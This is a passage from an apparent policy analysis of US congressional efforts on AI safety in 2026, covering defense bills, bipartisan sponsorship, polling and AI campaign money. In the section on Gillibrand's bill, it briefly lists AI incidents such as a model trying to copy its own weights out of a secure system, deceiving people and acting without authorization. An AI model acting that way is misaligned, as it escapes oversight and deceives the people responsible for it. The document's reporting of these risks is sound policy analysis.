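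The Pentagon's leaders also prioritize speed over the caution that parts of the act call for. In a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He set up a board to remove barriers to faster AI adoption. Kraus concluded that the department might apply Section 1533 with less emphasis on safety than its text suggests. The act leaves room for this because it lets the Pentagon decide what counts as good enough.

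### Keeping the subject alive, or changing it

On a sympathetic reading, Section 1535 kept AGI on the government's agenda while bills with stronger requirements stalled. It set a deadline, named the officials responsible and required a public report. Members can ask about that report at hearings and use its findings to justify further requirements. The autonomous weapons provisions are a good precedent, since Congress started with briefings and asked for more in each of the next two acts.

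On a skeptical reading, Congress turned a question about whether people can control advanced AI into one about how the US military should use it. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* supports this reading by listing the AGI policy under the heading "Accelerates Safe, Mission-Driven AI Adoption," alongside staff training and places to experiment with AI.

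Senator Jim Banks' letter, published by his office as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), also supports it. Most of his questions were about China, such as who leads its AI work and whether it could hide a data center. He also asked whether AI might become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, whether this could give one country a lasting lead, and how to detect a Chinese attempt. He did not ask whether either country could control the result, a worry Nathaniel Moran had raised at the China committee's hearing the year before.

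The skeptical reading fits the text better, though it is a little unfair to its drafters. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, so they can order it to make plans largely on their own. A duty on civilian AI companies would normally have needed the agreement of other committees, including Cruz's Commerce Committee. The override clause and the policy on reducing risk also go beyond what Rounds originally proposed. Their effect depends mostly on whether members keep asking about them, and Banks is the clearest example so far of a member who did.

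### The bills for fiscal 2027

Members had more reason to write detailed rules in 2026. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February, and Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in the dispute. On June 5 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days.

The House Armed Services Committee had approved its defense bill, H.R. 8800, the day before (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The Senate committee reported its version, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on June 15. Basumallik and colleagues compared how the two committees handled autonomous weapons:

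| | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Tells the Pentagon to update its policy within a year | Writes much more of the policy into law |
| Human control | Procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends the use of force | Minimum standards, using the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Waivers | Leaves details to the updated policy | Does not directly address the existing waiver process |

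The Senate committee's approach would bind a future defense secretary more tightly, because the Pentagon could not change those standards without Congress, but it could also leave the military with outdated rules. Basumallik and colleagues suggested having detailed rules expire after a year or two so that Congress would have to review them. The committees' bills also covered reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, using AI agents, and encouraging competition among AI suppliers.

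The difference fits a wider pattern. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House bill friendlier to industry and the Senate bill sometimes more rigid. The Senate bill limits some officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. A similar penalty for a late steering committee report could put pressure on the Pentagon.

Several other proposals would have kept provisions on AGI in the defense bill. In March, *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list from With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, included proposals to add China's progress toward AGI to a yearly report on China's military and to make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for dealing with threats from AGI. A similar House amendment, drafted for Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have had the officer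 prepare the Pentagon for AGI's national security implications.

Other members tried to add provisions affecting AI companies to the bill, as Grassley and Coons did with their whistleblower amendment. Another Senate amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, concerned collaboration on "adversarial threats and AI security risks." It defines terms from antitrust law, presumably so that competing developers could share warnings without being accused of collusion.

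Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further in a stand-alone bill she introduced on June 2, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Its list of incidents involving AI contractors includes automated research toward more powerful AI, as well as a model trying to copy its own weights out of a secure system, deceiving people, acting without authorization, or gaining abilities related to biological weapons. These are much closer to the concerns behind S. 2938 than anything in the 2026 defense authorization act. The Hugging Face attack would probably have fit the bill's definition of an incident if the Pentagon had been buying the models involved.

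Under Gillibrand's bill, a very senior official would also have to approve high-consequence uses of AI in writing before the military deployed them. The first use listed is selecting targets for a nuclear weapon or launching one. The official would have to make sure the Pentagon had tested the system and trained operators could override it. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress at least 15 days before deployment. No Republican joined Gillibrand, a Democrat, in introducing the bill, so it is not evidence of agreement between the parties.

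The annual defense bill became partisan for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked S. 4784 on July 14 over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Eight days later the House passed H.R. 8800 by 216–212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that House leaders also planned to attach a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate.

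The bill made little visible progress that fall. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed text with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called on Congress to add protections to the unfinished bill. As of early December, Congress did not appear to have released a compromise text.

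A late agreement is still possible. In 2025 negotiators released their text on December 7 and Trump signed it 11 days later. But if the 119th Congress ends without passing a defense act, members will have to start over on their AI provisions. The steering committee's report would still be due on January 31.

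## The alliance of populist conservatives and Democrats

Unlike the defense acts, the stand-alone bills list the members who chose to back them, who often come from both parties. News coverage tends to describe this support as an alliance between Democrats and populist conservatives, meaning Republicans and allied figures who distrust large technology companies and want to restrain them. That description fits the Senate sponsors fairly well but the House sponsors poorly.

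### Who signed which bills

The table covers bills from the 119th Congress on whistleblowers, testing, liability, safety plans and shutdown. The newest is the agent liability bill that Hawley promoted at his September hearing. He introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

The names come from official texts and two bill trackers, BillTrack50 and PolicyRisk. For the liability and shutdown bills, the table includes only the members who introduced them.

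| Member | Whistle-blowers (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Testing (S. 2938) | Product liability (AI LEAD Act) | Agent liability (Hawley–Murphy) | Safety plans (FRONTIER Act) | Shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Blackburn (R) | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Obernolte (R) | Yes | | | | Yes | |
| Lieu (D) | Yes | | | | | Yes |
| Grassley (R) | Yes | | | | | |
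| Blumenthal (D) | | Yes | | | | |
| Durbin (D) | | | Yes | | | |
| Murphy (D) | | | | Yes | | |
| Trahan (D) | | | | | Yes | |
| Moran (R) | | | | | | Yes |
| Others | Moolenaar (R); Coons, Klobuchar, Schatz, Slotkin, Foushee, Gottheimer, Harder, Levin, Vindman (D) | | | | Franklin, Houchin (R); Peters, Subramanyam (D) | |

At least 24 of the 535 members of Congress, 16 Democrats and eight Republicans, signed one or more of these bills. Only Hawley, Blackburn, Obernolte and Lieu signed more than one. Hawley signed every Senate bill in the table and is the only Republican sponsor of either liability bill. So the Senate alliance is largely Hawley working with a different Democrat on each bill, with some help from Blackburn.

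Unlike Hawley, none of the five House Republicans has built a reputation on fighting technology companies. Obernolte wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and Moolenaar chairs the committee on competition with China.

Obernolte and Lieu had led the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress. In April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). In a CNBC interview reposted by his office, Lieu said of a broad bill based on the task force's work, "It is not designed to be controversial." He had left out preemption and mandatory testing, the two subjects most likely to split the parties.

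### What a signature can prove

Some of the bills have very few cosponsors. S. 2938, the testing bill, had one when Hawley introduced it in September 2025, according to the Senate's official text. Blackburn became the second on March 19, 2026, a day after she released her own draft with the same testing program.

Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) described Blackburn's cosponsorship as potentially important because she chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the bill, but warned that industry opposition could stop it. None of the full committee's other 14 Republicans or 13 Democrats had signed on. The Democrats include Schatz, who had asked Altman in writing whether OpenAI's board had a duty to ensure that models were tested.

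The absence of Schatz's signature is almost no evidence that he opposes government testing. A member may not sign because nobody asked, because a rival bill seems better, or because the committee's leaders are negotiating something else. A signature is better evidence of a member's views, particularly from a Republican in the fall of 2026, when Trump was calling fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax."

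An even balance of parties on a short list of sponsors is much less informative, because sponsors arrange it. Solender described cooperation between the parties as a crucial first step in a Senate that needs 60 votes for most legislation. Hawley had good reason to recruit one Democrat, and Lieu to recruit one Republican, whatever other members of those parties thought. More members signed the whistleblower bills, and among them Democrats outnumbered Republicans ten to five.

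Members can also support the same bill for different reasons. When Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, backed the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act, she warned that the US could fall behind China if every state wrote its own AI rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). Much of the draft's appeal for her was that it would limit state regulation. Trahan wanted binding safety duties and accepted limits on the states as part of the deal.

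### Big companies, families and jobs

Hawley and his Democratic partners share an opponent in Big Tech. In his office's release on the testing bill, Hawley said that "Big Tech" companies were letting the risks of their products grow "unchecked and underreported." Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later joined Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companion chatbots away from minors. In another release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, Welch complained that "Big Tech isn’t doing enough" and said that children's safety must always come first. Blumenthal and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, were among that bill's first cosponsors.

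The GUARD Act is meant to protect children from chatbots and does not address rogue agents or nerve gas. It is relevant here because members who had already worked together against chatbot companies could take up the harder subject of catastrophic risk with partners they trusted, roughly as Hawley and Blumenthal did. But many members who would vote for such a bill may never take up catastrophic risk, so support for child safety bills is a poor measure of concern about it.

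Nathaniel Moran gave a more traditional conservative reason for the shutdown bill. "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build," he said in an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He may have meant "stewardship" as Christians often do, as people's responsibility to care for what God has entrusted to them, or simply as responsible management. He also said that AI was going to keep advancing, "and it should," which few populist critics of the industry would say.

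Democrats and others on the left often focus first on jobs. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to appeal to everyone when he endorsed S. 2938, asking for oversight that protects "our national security, our families, and our workforce." Such a broad appeal is an effective way to gather supporters for a bill, but they may disagree about what to cut when senators start negotiating.

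### Telling populists from national security conservatives

Populists share other Republicans' hostility to China. Hawley has a bill, S. 321, to decouple American AI from China (Steptoe, 2026). In October 2026, Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger AI guardrails, released an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026).

Populists think American AI companies are part of the danger and need legal restraint, while national security conservatives see them mainly as an asset in the contest with China. At Hawley's hearing in September, Rick Scott said repeatedly that "the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy our way of life," and concluded that the US had to stay competitive in AI (Roll Call). Hawley could agree with Scott about the party and still want OpenAI to pay for the damage if its agents shut down a hospital.

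The sponsor lists mostly support this. Mike Rounds, who wrote the bill for the Pentagon's AGI committee, and Jim Banks, who questioned Hegseth about it, are not on any of them. Moolenaar is the exception, since he signed the House whistleblower bill, but that bill also protects workers who report that someone could steal a company's advanced AI, which fits his work on China.

### Letters and endorsements

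The first outside supporters of the whistleblower bill were specialists. When the bill was introduced, the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025) listed six endorsers, including the National Whistleblower Center and the AI safety group Encode AI. Later that year, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican whose committee has the Senate bill. They said insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal," which gave the public and policymakers the evidence they needed to act.

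The letter's signers, listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, include the National Consumers League, the National Employment Law Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. No major conservative policy organization signed. The letter is good evidence that a Republican's bill appealed to labor, consumer and civil liberties groups, but it provides almost no evidence about the populist right.

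The letter that ARI and 19 other organizations sent to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, went further on catastrophic risk. They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." The signers included Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank that studies marriage and children. By signing, the institute endorsed a claim about human extinction, which goes well beyond the usual conservative concern about chatbots, though one such group does not establish a broader movement.

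Former Trump officials founded the America First Policy Institute. Its *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* (2025) lists the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee among the provisions the institute had focused on that year. The document describes the committee's job as evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks, and does not mention AGI.

This is fairly weak support. The same fact sheet covers housing allowances, missile defense and women's sports at the service academies. The institute put the committee under "Government Efficiency and Readiness," but listed the team that assesses the Pentagon's AI models under "Human Dignity and Trust." It was comfortable with government oversight of AI that the government buys, but that does not commit it to supporting oversight of AI that companies build for everyone else.

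Some groups have also tried to build conservative support. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Conservative activism after that date may partly reflect this spending. The project also suggests that people working on the issue full time thought Republican support still had to grow considerably.

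### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The alliance was most visible in Washington on September 15, 2026, when Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. Bannon was a White House strategist in Trump's first term and remains a Trump ally. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the event. In March it had published 33 principles, including that humans must remain in charge of AI.

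Several hundred people attended. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes a program that included religious leaders of various denominations, Hollywood actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whose warning about extinction had drawn wide attention that month, was also due to appear (Curi, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, 2026).

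Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Bannon, who spoke next, used language similar to Sanders's own, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs."

Sanders and Bannon disagreed on almost everything about how to respond. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence when he met Chinese President Xi Jinping at a summit the next week. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) concluded that speakers mostly agreed that stronger safeguards were needed but not on what they should be.

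Bannon also holds no office, and his appearance added no votes, though it may make it easier for a Republican senator to support an AI bill without seeming disloyal to Trump's movement.

### Ends against the middle

Political scientists call a coalition of the far left and far right "ends against the middle." If members of Congress are lined up from left to right, a single point on the line separates the yes votes from the no votes on an ordinary vote. In an ends-against-the-middle vote, the center votes yes and both ends vote no. In September 2008, for example, the House at first rejected a bank rescue after many conservative Republicans and left-wing Democrats voted against it. Many of the conservatives objected to government intervention, and many on the left objected to helping Wall Street.

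The far left and far right need to agree only that the bill is bad. Common statistical models estimate members' ideology from their votes by assuming that a single point on the ideological spectrum divides supporters from opponents, so they can place a far-left member who often votes with the far right much closer to the center than she really is.

The Pro-Human Assembly fits the pattern well, because Sanders and Bannon come from opposite ends of the political spectrum and neither party's leaders had adopted their demands. Democratic support for a pause also fits. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is Sanders' partner on a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the day after the assembly.

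The Democrats on the sponsor lists include Coons, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, all usually counted among their party's moderates. Sanders, Casar and Warren are on none of the lists, so the lists don't fit the idea of an alliance between populists in both parties. Trump, Cruz and Speaker Mike Johnson are among the main opponents of new rules, and they aren't centrists. Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

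The fight over the moratorium gives mixed evidence on whether the Republicans in this alliance are mainly populists. Early Republican opponents of the moratorium included Hawley and Rand Paul, but also Susan Collins, one of the most moderate Republicans in the Senate. Thom Tillis, another relative moderate, cast the only vote to keep it. He later rejected Trump's "hoax" label but still wanted the industry to take the lead, starting with "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. There is no recorded vote on a catastrophic-risk bill that could settle the question.

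A second line, from trust to distrust of large technology companies, would describe the Republicans better. Hawley and Cruz are both very conservative, but they would be far apart on it. Still, the idea of ends against the middle helps explain why the allies have had more success blocking measures than passing them. Members who opposed the moratorium because they cared about state sovereignty, country music or killer robots could all vote no. To pass a testing law, they would have to agree on who does the testing, what happens when a model does badly, and whether California may add its own rules.

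### Where the allies part

State preemption divides Democrats more than it divides Hawley from his partners. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act partly because it offered uniform standards instead of 50 different state rules. Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp wrote that Trahan faced significant pushback over preemption even before she released the June draft. Yet in September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for a deal on a strong one.

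Some safety advocates were willing to accept that deal. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the July version "very much a step in the right direction," and the researcher Anton Leicht called it "a good bill." But Encode AI also signed the September letter asking Congress to let states go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report from that month that Senate negotiators wanted to pair a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Populists who care about both states' power and rogue AI would have to choose between them.

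Hawley is closest to Democrats on liability, which is also where he is most isolated among Republicans, who have spent decades trying to limit lawsuits against business. Durbin and Murphy each introduced a liability bill with him. A House Democrat has also proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Courts may address liability before Congress does. Reason noted that two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, against Character Technologies and OpenAI, could clarify whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care.

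A pause has the least bipartisan support. Hawley's testing bill, the FRONTIER Act and the shutdown bill would all let companies keep developing stronger models unless something went wrong. Sanders' approach also depends on an agreement with Beijing, which Bannon and most Republicans would consider naive. Chip controls could in principle give Washington leverage to obtain a treaty, so Sanders' and Bannon's demands may be compatible, but a bill's sponsors would still have to decide whether the controls or the treaty should come first.

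The allies also trust different parts of the government. Hawley chose the Energy Department for testing, with results kept classified. At the assembly, Trahan praised her bill for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it," instead of inside "the national security apparatus." Lieu and Moran would give the shutdown power to the homeland security secretary, who would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). A classified program like Hawley's can handle weapons secrets safely, but voters and most outside researchers would have to take its conclusions on trust.

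Hawley was also more relaxed than many Democrats about the administration's role. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, "which is good," and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it." Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and did not think the industry should be free to do what it wants.

Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI down, and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." The day before, Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Both men preferred to rely on the presidency, though they wanted very different things from it. Democrats who wanted binding rules were unlikely to accept Trump's discretion as a substitute.

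## Public opinion, campaign money and lobbying

The public agrees on AI safety rules far more than Congress does. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, found that 91% thought it important for the US to establish guardrails for AI systems (74% very important, 17% somewhat), while 7% thought it unimportant.

"Guardrails" is a vague term, though. Someone who wants a federal testing law, someone who wants to keep chatbots away from children and someone who trusts companies' voluntary promises could all give the same answer. Quinnipiac also asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 86% were in favor and 9% against. This is better evidence because the question includes a drawback and rules out purely voluntary promises. It fits the FRONTIER Act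 better than it fits S. 2938, which sets no standard for models to meet. But respondents did not have to decide the details on which the bills' sponsors disagree.

### How far the public would go

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but far fewer want them to stop. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 47% of respondents chose slowing down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, the option closest to Bernie Sanders' proposed pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar preference for slowing over stopping that month.

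In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so. At the China committee's hearing in June 2025, however, members emphasized autonomous agents more than misuse by people.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, the goal members mentioned constantly in hearings.

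Both polls came out soon after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, so the news may have raised the numbers. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53% in the Quinnipiac poll, had changed little since March.

Voters in political battlegrounds also overwhelmingly favored a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test for models, according to a large survey described in Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. The survey appears to belong to a series, described in Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), whose organizers set out to find agreement between the parties.

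The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates regulation, polled states with competitive Senate races and toss-up House districts. According to AIPI's *New Polling*, 81% of respondents in both places preferred guardrails, while 6% and 8%, respectively, preferred no regulation. An advocacy group may choose questions that favor its position, but these results are fairly close to Quinnipiac's.

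### Party differences and question wording

Ortutay and Sanders described concern about AI as crossing party lines, and AIPI reported support for mandatory guardrails among voters of every affiliation. Smaller differences between the parties are hard to measure. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) covers a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Only 339 were Republicans and 362 Democrats, so the margin for each party is about seven points. A gap between the parties would have to be around 10 points to be clearly more than sampling error.

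Concern about jobs does differ widely by party. In a survey of 1,330 citizens from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Republican members of Congress might therefore hear less about AI from their supporters, even if those supporters would tell a pollster they favor safety rules.

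Wording can also create a party difference. In December 2025 Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told Democratic respondents that a bill to block state AI laws was "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans." Of those respondents, 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose the bill and 14% said they should support it. Many might have opposed anything Trump proposed. A survey experiment could separate opposition to the bill from opposition to Trump by describing the same bill to two randomly chosen groups and naming Trump to only one.

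Neither party has a secure advantage on the issue. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters and found Democrats ahead on handling AI by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. In September a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). The AP-NORC poll found that few people thought either party was better, though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the Miami Herald (2026) that concern in both parties "offers real potential rewards to either party" if that party can persuade the public. Those potential rewards give members of both parties a reason to sponsor bills.

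### An issue that few voters put first

After the November 2026 midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave this figure at a webinar covered by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drugmakers.

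The larger election surveys also suggest that voters had other priorities. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in 10 named the economy as the most important issue and about three in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

According to a headline reposted by the privacy group EPIC (*Tech Insider*, 2026), 56% of people "cite AI" in their vote. This could be compatible with Cygnal's 1% if Cygnal asked what mattered most and the other pollster asked whether AI mattered at all. Knowing what matters most to voters is usually more useful to a member deciding whether to defy party leaders.

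Still, in a House race with 300,000 voters, 1% is 3,000 people, enough to decide a very close contest if nearly all of them favor the same candidate. They would also have to care about the same issue. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the same webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control." A senator could respond to that feeling with a jobs program, a limit on data centers or a testing law.

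### What voters decided in November

The clearest votes were about data centers. Mills reported that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Because voters were making real decisions, these results are stronger evidence of anger at the industry than any poll. But people oppose data centers in their towns for many reasons, including electricity bills, water use and noise, and they can do so without thinking about whether AI could escape human control or help someone make a nerve agent.

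Candidates who wanted strict AI rules also won. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who called AI the most important issue of the election, won a Senate seat. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported that El-Sayed wanted a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. In Colorado's 8th District, Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Republican Gabe Evans. Curi credited Rutinel with sponsoring the nation's first comprehensive AI bill.

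These wins cannot be credited to AI. Democrats took control of Congress that night and won Senate races in states as conservative as Kansas and South Carolina, so many Democratic challengers would have done well whatever they said about AI. El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and affordability. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. That is plausible, but the results do not show that fear of an AI catastrophe changed any race.

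### Two networks of AI money

Most of the AI industry's campaign money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

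Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. This condition has limited effect if the nonprofit can spend other donations on elections.

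In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) used federal filings to count $79 million in spending by AI super PACs of all kinds on 68 House and Senate seats. About $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. So the industry's support was not limited to the party that opposed regulation, though much of the Democratic share went to one primary in New York.

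In that primary, in the 12th District, the two networks spent money over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. By Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on it. Leading the Future could still warn other candidates that it had beaten Bores.

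The table lists other races where AI groups spent money. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, for Darline Graham (R), mostly from Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost to El-Sayed |
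| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques won the primary and lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, against her in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election |
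| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Both networks backed losing Republicans, so these results are poor evidence that voters punished one side's policy. Voters often could not have known what that policy was. Curi reported that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI. In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, made AI an issue by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline."

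After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Does money change members' minds?

Groups can make their influence look greater by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main network and a model for the AI groups, advertised a success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, White (2026) reports that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

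Spending in support of a member in a safe seat might still buy goodwill, which election results would not reveal, or it might reward a view the member already held. White's tracker, *Election results*, lists about $2.8 million in super PAC support for Ritchie Torres, the New York Democrat, in his primary. Torres had described superintelligence as a prize for America in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future existed, so the group's money could not have led him to that view. The support may also have had nothing to do with his position on AI, because the tracker combines AI and crypto money and Torres is a well-known ally of the crypto industry.

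Threats are even harder to detect. A member who decides not to sponsor a testing bill because of what happened to Bores leaves no record, and neither does the donor, who no longer needs to spend anything. The best evidence would be a change in members' votes after a network helped or threatened them. That comparison isn't possible yet because neither chamber has held a recorded vote on a catastrophic-risk bill.

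### What lobbying reports leave out

Federal law requires organizations that lobby above certain thresholds to report each quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they discussed, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. That increase came before the 119th Congress began, and both amounts are far smaller than the super PACs' spending.

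Lobbyists do not have to disclose in these reports whether they supported a bill, how much of the money went to it or which members they met. A company lobbying to pass S. 2938 and one lobbying to kill it could therefore file identical entries for the bill. A rise in lobbying also does not show whether the lobbying or the congressional attention came first, since companies hire more lobbyists when Congress starts to threaten them.

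### Massie's claim

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, thinks tech industry money explains Congress's record on AI. After Amodei predicted an intense few months for AI legislation and promised to advocate strong guardrails, Massie replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and set up PACs to fund politicians. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

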